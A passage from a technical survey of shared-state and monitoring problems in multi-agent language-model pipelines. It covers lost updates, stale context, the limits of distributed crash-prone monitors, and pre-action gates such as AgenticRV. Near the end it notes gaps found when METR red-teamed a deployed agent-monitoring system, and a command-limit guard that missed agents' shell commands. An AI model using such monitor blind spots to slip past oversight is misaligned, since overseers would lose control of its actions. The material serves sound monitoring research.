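Khan then compared both methods of prevention with an unprotected system, again with 100 runs of each workload:

| Method | Planner and executor | Problem report | Editor and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Lock before reading | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Check before writing | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The remaining 3% came from operations that wrote nothing to the memory and so skipped the check. The second agent read an early version of the problem report and sent its conclusion in a message. A stricter check covers these operations too, and Khan proves that it prevents all stale generation in the model.

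Both methods have zeros for the editor and reviewer because they discarded the reviewer's write in every run. This prevented the anomaly, but it lost the reviewer's work and wasted the model call.

Khan compared average runs and detected no added cost from checking before writing. In the problem-report workload, locking cost 62% more than no protection with GPT-4o and 124% more with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking made little difference to cost in the other two workloads.

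Checking uses more tokens as conflicts increase, because each rejected write requires another model call. In a test with up to 16 agents competing for the same cells, Khan found that the percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the percentage of writes rejected. Agents therefore need about 11% more tokens if the system rejects one write in ten, and about 54% more if it rejects half. Checking is a good choice when conflicts are rare, but when they are common, making agents wait for a lock before they start generating may use fewer tokens.

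Preventing causal cascades has a different drawback, because the system has to undo more work. Khan tested this with a planner, an executor and a supervisor that could withdraw the plan. The supervisor withdrew it in 120 of 600 runs. The executor's result remained in all 120 when there was no protection, but the protected system removed it every time, as the rule requires, so one in five runs ended without a result from the executor.

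### Lost updates and reordered effects in released software

In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, users could see a to-do list while the agents worked, but it disappeared at the end of the run. The application uses LangGraph, a framework in which agents share named pieces of state and each new value replaces the old one by default. A later step with nothing to add wrote an empty value, which erased the list.

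Khan reproduced the bug with two to-do items, and both disappeared. A rule that merges new values into the existing list preserved both. Khan also proved in a simplified model of LangGraph that no item can be lost if every update adds to the list. The fix caused another problem in deer-flow, because a different component had declared the same list with an incompatible type. All components have to use the same rule for combining updates, even if they never run at the same time.

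LangGraph reports an error if two parallel steps write to the same piece of state without a merge rule. Khan found mentions of this error in 34 outside projects. But the to-do list disappeared without any error, so a search for error messages would miss such cases.

Khan found lost updates in a second system, Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents each tried to add a step to a shared plan at the same time. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, so on average only one survived each round.

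Khan classifies these losses as lost updates without stale generation, because Letta shows each agent the current block before every model call. This argument is not fully convincing, because a refresh before the call can't protect against a change during the call, which is when the date changes in the travel example. Khan tried to settle the question by intercepting the model calls, but this didn't work.

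**Reordered effects** can occur in LangGraph when a model requests several tool calls in one turn. The framework runs them at the same time, so the fastest takes effect first. Khan tested this using simulated tools with different delays for five steps that have to happen in order: create a database, set up its structure, load data, build a search index and open the database to live traffic. In some runs, the system sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet.

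How often this happened depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini requested several calls at once in all 30 of its turns, and in 22 of those turns the calls took effect in the wrong order. Llama 3.2 requested several at once in three of its 30 turns, and the order was wrong in two of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one call at a time, so the problem never arose.

A monitor that reads the conversation would miss all of these errors, because LangGraph lists the results in the order the model requested them, even if the effects occurred in a different order. The monitor needs a record of when each tool took effect. Alternatively, the system can run the calls one after another. This removed the problem in all 33 turns with several calls, but it loses the time saved by running them together.

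### Rejecting writes based on old files

In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the pre-write check to teams of coding agents. Such teams often give each agent its own copy of the code and merge the copies at the end. Two agents may then make incompatible choices and discover this only after finishing. In STORM, the system Liu and colleagues propose, all agents work on the same files.

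STORM gives each file a version number, which goes up with every change, and records the version of each file that an agent has read. A write is valid only if all of these files are still at the recorded versions. If agent A reads `prices.py` and then edits `checkout.py`, STORM rejects the edit if `prices.py` has changed since agent A read it. Agent A receives the current content of `checkout.py` and a list of the other files that have changed, and can try again. It also gets a short reservation on `checkout.py`, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

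The main test used 16 Python libraries from which most of the code had been removed. A manager divided the missing parts among up to four agents. The table gives the average share of tests passed per library, with the share of all tests passed in brackets:

| Model | Single agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% (20.7%) | 63.8% (24.6%) | 82.5% (46.2%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% (34.0%) | 57.4% (16.7%) | 70.5% (61.4%) |
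| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% (26.8%) | 44.0% (18.5%) | 63.2% (32.3%) |

STORM did better than separate copies with all three models, but with two of them a single agent had a higher average per library than STORM. STORM's advantage over a single agent came mainly from large libraries with many tests. On a second benchmark, in which agents write the code for published research papers, STORM scored 74.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 72.7 for separate copies and 68.7 for a single agent.

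Much of the improvement may come from STORM's instruction to leave a short comment above each piece of code explaining its purpose, rather than from the version check. Without these comments, the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 82.5% to 70.9% per library and from 46.2% to 26.6% of all tests. The 26.6% is only two points above the result for separate copies. The version check ensures that an agent has seen the current files, but the agent also has to understand what its teammates are trying to do.

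The check can miss conflicts because agents can change files with shell commands, and STORM can detect those changes only afterwards. It also rejects harmless edits when two agents work on different functions in the same file. Even when two edits each pass the check, they may not work together, for example if the manager has divided the task badly. In nearly all failed runs, STORM had accepted edits by different agents to the same file.

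### Old information in an agent's context

STORM checks information only when an agent writes to a file, so an agent can still give a wrong answer based on a file it read earlier. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) illustrates this with an online shop. The agent reads a file that sets the minimum order for free shipping at 100 dollars, and someone then lowers the minimum to 50. When a customer asks about a 60-dollar order, the agent says that shipping is not free, because the old figure is still in its context, the text the model receives with each call.

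The Concord system treats an observation as stale if it is still in the agent's context but reading the source again would give a different result. Concord records which source each part of the context came from. When a source changes, it corrects small differences directly in the context. If the change is large, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the source again.

The test had 40 questions, each with a set of files that contained the answer. The files were first altered to include a false fact. As soon as the agent had read it, the test program restored the true version. The table shows how many questions the agents answered correctly:

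| What happened after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent received a warning | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to look at the differences | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord updated the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The warnings often failed because the agents didn't act on them. With GLM 5.2, the agent answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after a warning, but in only 6 of the other 22. Concord also used 41% to 53% fewer tokens than the method that made agents look at the differences.

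The perfect scores come from a small test in which Concord could observe every change. Concord monitors only edits made with one particular tool, so it would miss any other change. It also doesn't revise conclusions the agent has already drawn. If the agent had written "orders under 100 dollars pay for shipping" in its plan, Concord would correct the figure from the file but not the plan. To catch this, a monitor would have to track which parts of the plan depended on which observations, much as FORGE does for actions.

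### Deciding between conflicting claims

The methods so far assume that the latest value is the right one. But if one agent writes that the trip starts on 14 June and another writes 21 June, the later claim may be the mistake. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a fixed rule for such cases that doesn't use a language model. It gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, which is the average of three numbers:

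- **Recency** starts at 1 and by default halves every 24 hours.
- **Evidence** depends mainly on the source. A verified statement from the user counts as 1, a database record as 0.9 and an agent's claim without evidence as 0.3.
- **Trust** is the share of the agent's earlier claims in the same field that turned out to be correct. A new agent starts at 0.5.

The claim with the higher score wins. If the scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both claims and leaves the existing one active.

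Suppose the memory contains the date 14 June from a day-old database record, and all agents are new. That claim scores (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.63. If the user now says 21 June, the new claim scores (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83 and replaces the old one. If an agent instead claims 21 June without evidence, the new claim scores (1 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.60. This is too close to 0.63 to decide, so the system keeps both dates and 14 June stays active.

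Jlassi and colleagues compared this rule with the usual practice of letting the last write win. On a set of questions with conflicting web sources, cases where a wrong claim won although the right one was available fell from 54 to 4 with the rule. On a larger synthetic dataset, they fell from 777 to 254.

Much of this reduction comes from deciding fewer cases. The rule decided only 21% of the web questions, compared with 89% for last write wins, and 58% of the synthetic cases, compared with 97%. Among the cases it did decide, the rate of such errors fell from 12.2% to 3.9% on the web questions and from 23.3% to 12.7% on the synthetic cases. But it reached the right answer in only 40% of all synthetic cases, compared with 57% for last write wins. The rule is therefore useful if a wrong value does more harm than an open question and someone is available to settle the open questions.

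The rule always gives the same result if the claims arrive in the same order. When agents submitted their claims at the same time, 30% of runs in one of three workloads ended in the same state as the reference run, and none did in the other two. No claims were lost, but different ones were active at the end. One likely reason is that when two scores are close, the claim that arrives first stays active. To get the same result every time, the system would also have to process the claims in a fixed order.

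## What monitors that run asynchronously and may crash can decide

The anomaly detectors for shared memory depend on one log that lists every operation in its true order. Suppose instead that there is no such log, and each agent has its own monitor, which sees only that agent's requests to the shared memory and the replies. The monitors can communicate, but any of them may crash, meaning it stops and never resumes. Together they have to decide whether the shared memory is working correctly.

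### Why the monitors cannot simply agree

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one participant may crash. For monitors, consensus means comparing what they have seen and settling on one verdict. Each monitor starts with a provisional verdict, and all monitors that keep running must end with the same final verdict, which has to be one of the provisional ones.

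A crashed monitor looks the same as a slow one. A monitor that waits for a crashed one will wait forever, so if any number of monitors may crash, each must be able to finish without waiting for the others. Algorithms with this property are called wait-free.

Two monitors are enough to show the problem. M1's provisional verdict is "violated" and M2's is "satisfied". Each writes its verdict to a memory that the monitors share, and then reads what is there. There are three possible outcomes:

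| Order of steps | M1 finds | M2 finds |
|---|---|---|
| M1 writes and reads before M2 writes | Only its own verdict | Both verdicts |
| Both write before either reads | Both verdicts | Both verdicts |
| M2 writes and reads before M1 writes | Both verdicts | Only its own verdict |

In the first row, M1 reads only its own verdict, so it has to choose "violated", and M2 has to choose the same. M2 reads the same verdicts in the second row as in the first, so it chooses "violated" again, and M1 has to match it. M1 can't tell the second row from the third, so it also chooses "violated" in the third. But in that row M2 reads only its own verdict and has to choose "satisfied", so the two disagree. If the monitors write and read more often, there are more possible outcomes, but they still form an unbroken chain in which at least one monitor can't tell each outcome from the next.

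### How many opinions the monitors need

If the monitors can't agree, each can give an opinion, and an overseer can interpret the whole collection. *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring* (Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, 2014) examines how many different opinions the monitors need. It requires only that a correct state and an incorrect state never produce the same collection of opinions.

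One of their examples is the election of a leader. Suppose the agents in a pipeline have to choose one of themselves to do all the merging. Each monitor knows which agent its own agent has named. The state is correct if every agent that has reported so far names the same agent, and that agent is among those that have reported. Each monitor writes down its agent's choice, reads all the choices recorded at that moment and gives one of three opinions:

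- **Green:** all the choices are the same, and the chosen agent has reported.
- **Orange:** all the choices are the same, but the chosen agent hasn't reported yet.
- **Red:** at least two choices differ.

The overseer concludes that the state is correct if there is at least one green and no red. Here is what happens if agent 1 names agent 2, and agents 2 and 3 each name themselves:

| Agents that have reported | State | Opinions so far |
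|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incorrect | Orange |
| 1 and 2 | Correct | Orange, green |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Incorrect | Orange, green, red |

A monitor gives its opinion only once and can't withdraw it when more agents report, so each reversal requires a new opinion that overrides the earlier ones. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no method with only two opinions works for this property.

They call the length of the longest such alternating sequence the property's alternation number, k, which is 3 in the example. For every k up to the number of monitors, they show that some property with alternation number k needs at least k opinions, and that k + 1 opinions are always enough.

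These results are for a static system, in which each monitor looks once at a state that doesn't change. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues extend them to a system that moves through a sequence of states in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*. In their example, every request must eventually get an acknowledgement, and no acknowledgement may come before its request. Four verdicts are enough for one monitor that sees everything: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. They are not enough for two monitors and two request-acknowledgement pairs. A monitor that has seen an acknowledgement without a request can't report a violation, because the other monitor may have seen the request.

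Here k is the number of changes between correct and incorrect as the monitors learn more about the current state. Some properties need at least k + 1 verdicts. The conference version, by Fraigniaud, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2016), introduced a family of logics with 2k + 4 verdicts that express different degrees of certainty. In the journal version, 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 verdicts are enough, where ⌈k/2⌉ is half of k, rounded up. For k = 4, that is 8 verdicts instead of 12.

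Both versions assume that the system doesn't move to its next state until every working monitor has observed the current one, communicated with the others and reported. The monitors therefore have the order of all earlier states and can lack information only about the present one. To meet this assumption, an agent pipeline would have to pause after each event. It would also need a time limit for deciding that a silent monitor has crashed, and no time limit is safe in an asynchronous system.

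### Linearizability

*Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) studies monitors for a service that keeps running while they work. The simplest such service is a register, a single memory cell that agents can read and write. Suppose a Planner writes numbered versions of a plan to a register that starts at 0, and an Executor reads them.

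An operation consists of a request and its reply. One operation precedes another in real time if its reply comes before the other's request. If neither precedes the other, they overlap. A history of requests and replies is linearizable if all its operations can be arranged in a single sequence that follows two rules:

1. Every read returns the value of the last write before it, or 0 if there is none.
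2. If one operation precedes another in real time, it also comes first in the sequence.

An operation with no reply yet can be given a suitable one or left out. Sequential consistency is a weaker condition that, instead of rule 2, requires each agent's own operations to stay in order.

| History | Linearizable? | Sequentially consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| The Planner writes 1 and gets a reply. The Executor then reads 1. | Yes | Yes |
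| The Planner's write of 1 overlaps the Executor's read, which returns 0. | Yes | Yes |
| The Planner writes 1 and gets a reply. The Executor then reads 0. | No | Yes |

In the last row, the Executor would carry out an old plan after the register had confirmed the new one. Sequential consistency allows this because the read can come before the write in the sequence.

For runs that continue forever, Castañeda and Rodríguez count a run as correct only if every finite beginning of it satisfies the condition.

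### Strong and weak decidability

Each monitor goes through the same steps for every operation of its agent. It notes the request, communicates with the other monitors if necessary, and passes the request to the register. When the reply arrives, it can communicate again, and it then reports YES or NO. Castañeda and Rodríguez define two standards for these reports:

- **A property is strongly decidable** if some algorithm ensures that no monitor ever reports NO in a correct run and at least one does in every incorrect run. The group is then both sound and complete.
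- **A property is weakly decidable** if some algorithm ensures that every monitor reports NO only finitely many times in a correct run, and infinitely many times in an incorrect one.

Weak decidability is for properties that can only be settled in the long run. It allows any finite number of wrong reports, so an overseer can't rely on any particular NO.

Every strongly decidable property is also weakly decidable, because the monitors can record the first NO in their shared memory and repeat it forever. Ruling out weak decidability therefore also rules out strong decidability.

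### The proof that linearizability is undecidable

Suppose some algorithm weakly decides whether the register is linearizable. Consider a run E in which the Planner and the Executor each perform one operation per round. Round r goes as follows:

1. The Planner's monitor notes the request "write r" and finishes any communication it does before sending a request.
2. The Executor's monitor notes the request "read" and does the same.
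3. The Planner's request goes to the register, and the reply comes back.
4. The Executor's request goes to the register, and the reply is r.
5. The Planner's monitor finishes its communication and reports.
6. The Executor's monitor finishes its communication and reports.

Run E is linearizable because the Executor always reads the value the Planner has just written. Each monitor therefore reports NO only finitely many times.

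Another run, F, is the same except that steps 3 and 4 are swapped in every round. In F, the Executor reads r before the Planner has sent the request to write it, so F is not linearizable.

Each of the two swapped steps is an exchange between one agent and the register, and neither reads or changes the monitors' shared memory, so both monitors see the same requests, replies and messages in F as in E and give the same reports. They report NO only finitely many times in F, but weak decidability requires infinitely many. So no such algorithm exists, and linearizability is not strongly decidable either.

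No monitor crashes in this proof, but the possibility of a crash matters because it rules out locks. If each monitor had to hold a lock from before step 3 until its reply arrived, the order of the operations would be known. But a monitor that crashed while holding the lock would block all the others forever.

Better communication between the monitors doesn't help. The proof still holds if their memory supports operations such as compare-and-swap, which changes a value only if it still equals one the caller specifies. Monitors can use that operation to reach consensus on a verdict despite crashes, but their agreement wouldn't guarantee that the verdict was right.

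### Why sequential consistency fails too

If we look only at complete rounds, the swap preserves sequential consistency, which ignores the real-time order between different agents. The operations in F can be arranged as write 1, read 1, write 2, read 2 and so on, which respects each agent's own order.

Every finite beginning of a run has to be sequentially consistent. When the Executor's first read returns 1 in run F, the Planner hasn't sent its request yet. The history up to that point therefore contains no write, and no arrangement of its operations makes a read of 1 valid. So F is incorrect and E is correct, but the monitors still can't tell them apart.

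This strict definition makes sense for a monitor that gives verdicts during the run. A register that returns a value before any process has written it is faulty, even if a process writes that value later.

### Only properties without real-time constraints are decidable

Castañeda and Rodríguez extend the argument to all properties and all sets of verdicts. They call a property real-time oblivious if a correct run stays correct whenever its first n requests and replies, for any n, are reordered in a way that keeps each agent's own requests and replies in order.

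They prove that monitors can decide a property only if it is real-time oblivious. The theorem holds for any number of verdicts, even infinitely many, and whatever the verdicts mean. It requires only that some test on all the reports in a run gives "true" for exactly the correct runs.

The proof turns the original run into the shuffled one by moving one request or reply at a time to an earlier position. Each move has two stages:

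1. Suppose an event of agent A has to move ahead of some events of other agents. First move any work that A's monitor does during that stretch to before the stretch. The monitors may now find different things in their memory and give different reports. But the order of requests and replies hasn't changed, so the run is still correct and the reports must still pass the test.
2. Now move A's event. This changes the order of requests and replies, but no monitor can notice. The reports stay the same and still pass the test, so the new run must be correct as well.

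After a finite number of moves, the run has reached the shuffled order and is still correct.

Castañeda and Rodríguez call the theorem a characterisation, but it gives only a necessary condition. A property can be real-time oblivious without being strongly decidable. Suppose agents count finished tasks on a shared counter with three rules:

1. An agent never reads a number lower than its own count of additions.
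2. An agent never reads a lower number than it read before.
3. If the additions stop, all agents eventually read the correct total.

Suppose agent 1 adds one and reads 1 from then on, while agent 2 keeps reading 0. If this continues forever, it breaks rule 3, so under strong decidability some monitor has to report NO at some point. But agent 2 may begin to read 1 right after that report. The run is then correct, and the NO was wrong. (The paper's own example has agent 1 read 0 after its addition, which already breaks rule 1, but the argument works with this change.)

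The counter is still weakly decidable. Each monitor announces its agent's additions before they go to the counter. The monitor reports NO whenever a reading differs from the announced total or the total has just changed. If it detects a breach of rule 1 or 2, it reports NO forever.

Even this becomes impossible under a fourth rule, that no read may return more than the number of additions that began before the read ended. The rule depends on real time, so the theorem applies. Castañeda and Rodríguez conjecture that the only strongly decidable properties are those that a service could satisfy without any communication between its processes.

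### Replies with timestamps

The monitors can do better if the replies contain information about order. Castañeda and Rodríguez put a wrapper around the register that handles each call as follows:

1. It announces the request in a shared memory.
2. It passes the request to the register and receives the reply.
3. It takes a snapshot of all requests announced so far, by any agent.
4. It returns the reply together with this snapshot, which serves as a timestamp.

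The timestamp is a set of requests, not a clock time. It contains every operation that preceded this one and some that overlapped it. Any two timestamps are either equal or nested, so the monitors can order them and reconstruct a history. In this history, each operation lasts only from its announcement to its snapshot, which is shorter than the agent's call to the wrapper. Calls that ran one after the other still appear that way, but some overlapping calls may too.

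The monitors report NO if the reconstructed history is not linearizable. If the actual run was not linearizable, they are certain to find this, because shortening operations can only add constraints on their order. But they may also report NO about a run that was linearizable. Here is an example:

1. The Planner calls the wrapper to write 1, but the wrapper is slow and doesn't announce the request yet.
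2. The Executor calls the wrapper to read. The wrapper announces the read, and the register returns 1.
3. The Executor's wrapper takes its snapshot, which contains only the read, and returns the reply.
4. The Planner's wrapper announces the write and completes it.

The two calls overlapped, so the write can be placed before the read, and the run is linearizable from the agents' point of view. But in the reconstructed history, the read ended before the write began, so the monitors report NO.

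Castañeda and Rodríguez call this a false negative because the negative answer, NO, is wrong about this run. It would usually be called a false alarm. A false negative usually means a violation that a monitor misses, which their guarantee doesn't allow.

This guarantee, which Castañeda and Rodríguez call predictive strong decidability, also allows this kind of false alarm only if the wrapped service could have produced the reconstructed history without any monitor noticing a difference. In the example, the Planner could have made its call after step 3, and the agents would then have seen a real violation. An overseer can therefore conclude from a NO that the service can fail, but not that it failed in this run.

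The register in the example really was faulty, because it returned 1 before it received the write. Every such alarm about linearizability indicates a real fault in the register, although the paper doesn't put it this way. The register always handles an operation between the announcement and the snapshot. If one operation ends before another begins in the reconstructed history, the register also finished the first before it received the second. So a violation in the reconstructed history is also a violation by the register itself.

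The method works for the linearizability of queues, stacks and other objects whose operations are always available. It works less well for properties that are settled only in the long run:

| Property | Without timestamps | With timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizable register | Not decidable | Strongly, apart from the false alarms described |
| Counter with rules 1 to 3 | Weakly | Weakly |
| Counter with rules 1 to 4 | Not decidable | Weakly, apart from similar false alarms |
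| Shared log in which every entry eventually appears to all agents | Not decidable | Not decidable |

The monitors fail because the shared log can keep causing false alarms. The log can omit a new entry until every monitor has reported NO, then show it, and do the same with the next entry once the reports have returned to YES. Every entry eventually appears, so the run is correct, but the monitors report NO infinitely often. Timestamps don't help, because the order of the operations is already known.

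The wrapper and the monitors need only a memory that supports reading and writing. They can also work by exchanging messages, as long as fewer than half of them crash.

Once the monitors have a history with the order of requests and replies, checking it is only a computational problem. Lee and Mathur (2025) note in *Efficient Decrease-and-Conquer Linearizability Monitoring* that the check is NP-complete for registers, but takes only about n log n time for n operations if no value is written twice. Their tool supports several types of data structure and can check a million operations in under a second. A designer can therefore make the check much faster by attaching a unique identifier to every value that agents write.

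### Where to record a tool call

The wrapper's records don't coincide exactly with the start and end of the operation. Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026) study the consequences of this gap in *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*. A monitor has to determine whether one operation ended before another began from only the entries it writes around or within each operation.

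Consider a harness that records an agent's tool calls. It can write "start" before it calls the tool and "end" after the tool returns, so the entries lie outside the operation. Alternatively, the tool itself can write both entries while it is working, so that they lie inside. The table shows two cases, with times in seconds:

| | Backup ends at 4.0, migration begins at 4.5 | Backup ends at 4.0, migration begins at 3.8 |
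|---|---|---|
| True relation | Backup came first | They overlapped |
| Entries outside: backup "end", migration "start" | 4.7, 4.4 | 4.2, 3.7 |
| Conclusion | They may have overlapped: **missed precedence** | They may have overlapped: correct |
| Entries inside: backup "end", migration "start" | 3.5, 4.6 | 3.5, 3.9 |
| Conclusion | Backup came first: correct | Backup came first: **false precedence** |

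Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this pattern is general:

- **Recording outside never reports a false precedence.** The backup's "end" entry comes after the backup has really ended, and the migration's "start" entry comes before the migration really begins. If the first entry is earlier than the second, the backup must have ended before the migration began.
- **Recording inside never misses a true precedence.** The backup's "end" entry now comes before the real end, and the migration's "start" entry comes after the real beginning. If the backup really came first, the entries must be in that order too.

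If both entries come just before the events they describe, or both just after, the monitor can make both kinds of error.

No placement avoids both errors. The log does not record the exact moment when a tool returns control to the harness, only entries before and after it. The same is true of the moment when another tool call begins. In an asynchronous system, the gaps between these entries can overlap. When they do, the backup may end just before or just after the migration begins, and the log is identical in both cases. The monitor therefore has to give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

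The proof assumes that the monitor has the exact order of all its own entries, so a better log doesn't help. Writing more entries doesn't help either, because there is always a gap between an entry and the event it describes.

Where the harness should record events depends on the rule. For "the backup must finish before the migration begins", a false precedence would hide a violation, so the harness should record outside the calls and accept some false alarms. To detect a linearizability violation, however, the monitor needs precedences as evidence. Recording outside the register's operations then avoids false alarms but can miss violations. Recording inside them avoids missed violations but can cause false alarms.

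This also explains why an alarm from the timestamping wrapper can be read in two ways. The wrapper's announcement and snapshot happen outside the register's operation but inside the agent's call to the wrapper. The wrapper therefore never raises an alarm when the register is correct, and it never misses a violation that shows in the agents' calls. But it can raise an alarm about calls that looked correct to the agents, or miss a register fault hidden by overlapping calls.

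Vector clocks don't solve the problem, because they show no order between tool calls that exchange no information, however far apart in time the calls are. Overlapping calls can also exchange information while they run, so a causal link between two calls doesn't prove that one ended before the other began. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that tools for tracing requests across services have the same limitation, since they record only when a call enters and leaves each service.

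They also tested three ways of ordering the entries, using a queue with a deliberate fault and recording outside the operations in every case. With a single central counter, they detected the fault in 100% of runs, even with few threads. With a counter split among the threads, detection was slightly lower with two threads but reached 100% with 16. When each thread read all the others' records, they detected the fault in fewer runs if there were few threads.

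The central counter slowed down under heavy load. With 64 threads performing 10,000 operations each, runs took 700 ms on average, compared with about 575 ms for the other two methods. The counter still handled around 900,000 operations per second, far more than a group of language-model agents would produce, so a pipeline can use the simple central counter.

### When agent systems escape these limits

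The impossibility results assume that the service may behave in any way, that its replies don't reveal their order, and that no monitor can wait for another. In many agent systems, at least one of these assumptions is false.

**The store can number its own writes.** If it assigns each number as it applies the write and returns the number with every read, run F can't happen, because a value has no number until someone has written it. Monitors can then check that no agent's reads go backwards and that no number refers to two different values. STORM's version check uses such numbers to reject edits based on old files. But the monitors have to trust the store, since a faulty one could number a value that nobody had written.

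Numbering only the writes doesn't reveal every stale read. Suppose the Planner's sixth write has finished, and the Executor then reads version 5. This is a violation, but it would be allowed if the read had overlapped the write. The replies are the same in both cases. The store can make the two cases distinguishable by numbering reads and writes in one sequence. A read numbered after the sixth write must then return version 6 or newer. This works if a single copy of the data handles all operations. A secondary copy that has fallen behind might give the read an old number along with the old value.

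**All calls can pass through one program**, which handles them one at a time and keeps a log. The monitors then read the order from the log instead of inferring it. But no agent can use the store while this program is down. This matters little if the agents already run under a single harness, because they would stop anyway if the harness crashed.

**Agents can hand over work by message.** Suppose the Planner waits for the register's reply, then tells the Executor that version 6 is ready, and the Executor reads the register only after receiving this message. The write then precedes the read in the causal order, so the two can't be reordered. If the harness records the message, a monitor can check that the read returned version 6 or newer. An Executor that doesn't wait for such a message before reading the register can still receive an old plan without any monitor being able to prove it.

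**Clocks with a known maximum error** also help, but for tool calls the harness must limit the delay between a call and its log entry as well. If the clocks differ by at most 10 ms and each entry is logged within 50 ms of the event it describes, two entries with timestamps more than 110 ms apart are in the same order as their events.

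## Stopping an action before it takes effect while other agents act

A monitor that only reports can return "not yet known" and wait for more evidence. A gate holds an action back until the monitor gives a verdict, so waiting also delays the action. If the gate releases an email or a payment by mistake, a later verdict can't undo the error. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a gate called AgenticRV and the conditions under which such a gate prevents every violation. One condition is that actions take effect one at a time, which a pipeline of several agents doesn't ensure by itself.

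AgenticRV's example is an agent that responds to incidents. It collects diagnostics, gets approval for a repair, saves a checkpoint, carries out the repair and sends a report to someone outside. Its actions pass through LangGraph, the framework that runs its steps; MCP, the interface it uses to call outside tools; and A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol agents use to find each other and hand over tasks. AgenticRV has an adapter for each of these that turns activity into events in a common format and passes them to the monitors.

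### Held and observed events

For a held event, the adapter reports an operation before it runs and delays it until the monitors respond. An observed event is only reported while or after it happens, so a gate can't block it. In LangGraph, AgenticRV can hold a call to a wrapped tool, but it only observes a step passing its output to the next. In A2A, it can hold an outgoing message but only observes the status updates it receives, since it doesn't control the remote agent.

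An event's label doesn't show whether the action could have been blocked or only observed. An adapter may report an MCP request before the request runs and still be unable to stop it, because the designer set the adapter to observe only. A log entry that precedes an action is therefore not evidence that a gate could have blocked it.

### When a view is sufficient

The designer chooses which events and fields each monitor receives. A monitor that checks reports for secrets needs their text, while one that checks the timing of approvals needs only a few yes-or-no facts. Ferrando gives a test for whether a monitor receives enough. A view is sufficient for a question if any two histories that look the same in that view have the same answer. In symbols, for all histories τ and τ′ that the pipeline can produce:

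obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

For a history τ, obs(τ) is what the monitor receives and b(τ) is the correct answer. A monitor can always give the correct answer exactly when any two histories with the same obs(τ) also have the same b(τ). This condition is necessary because the monitor must give the same answer for histories it can't tell apart. It is sufficient because the monitor can respond to each observation with the correct answer for any history that produces it.

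Suppose a manager approves a report on incident A, and the agent then asks to send a report on incident B. If the view leaves out the incident numbers, the request looks as if it matches the approval. Rules that count steps can fail less obviously. If an approval is valid for six steps and the designer filters out the diagnostic steps to save space, an old approval will seem more recent than it is.

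A gate with an insufficient view can still be safe if it refuses every request that might be unsafe, but it will also refuse some harmless ones. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves a more general version of the test. An agent can always choose a valid action if and only if some action is valid in every situation that fits its view. For a gate, refusing is usually that action. If there is no such action, the agent can only guess. When k situations look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them, no method can guarantee a success rate above 1/k.

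Heng also tested whether more reasoning helps. A language model had to name the current version of a setting from a log of changes. It solved all 40 tasks when it could read the last entry. When Heng hid that entry, three versions were consistent with the log, and the model solved only 12 to 17 tasks, whether it reasoned for longer, worked with a reviewer or took a majority vote. When Heng added one sentence naming the current version, the model solved all 40 again. Replacing a monitor with a more capable model won't make up for missing information either.

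### Attempts and effects

A blocked request is an attempt that had no effect. Suppose the incident agent requests a repair without approval, the gate blocks it, and the agent then gets approval and asks again. A monitor for the rule "never request an unapproved repair" has already given the final verdict "violated". A gate that relies on this verdict will block the second request and every later one. Blocking them may be the right way to deal with a faulty agent, but it doesn't mean the requests are unsafe.

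To let the agent recover after a blocked action, the monitor should check whether the next action, added to the effects completed so far, would break the rule. A separate monitor can record the blocked attempt for an audit. Resetting the monitor after each block is not a good solution because it would also erase approvals and revocations that still matter.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that separates attempts from effects by testing each proposed call on a copy of its world model. The monitor updates the original model only if the verdict permits the call. In the simulated missions, the agent still reached an outcome that followed the rules in four out of five episodes where a call was refused.

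### The prevention proposition

Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far and x the next proposed effect. Let L be the set of all sequences that contain no violation of a given safety property. Ferrando proves that the completed effects always stay within L under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through a gate.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks the actual sequence u.
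3. The gate rejects every x that would take the sequence ux outside L.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, keeps the action from running.

The proof is by induction. The empty sequence contains no violation. A blocked action leaves u unchanged. If the gate releases x, then ux is in L, because the gate would otherwise have blocked x.

Condition 1 is the complete mediation that FORGE also requires. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found gaps in the coverage of a deployed monitoring system, so a designer has to show that coverage is complete. A gate can also fail by measuring the wrong thing. In one of Heng's experiments, a guard meant to enforce a limit of 20 commands made no difference in 27 runs because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the teams issued 22 to 67 shell commands.

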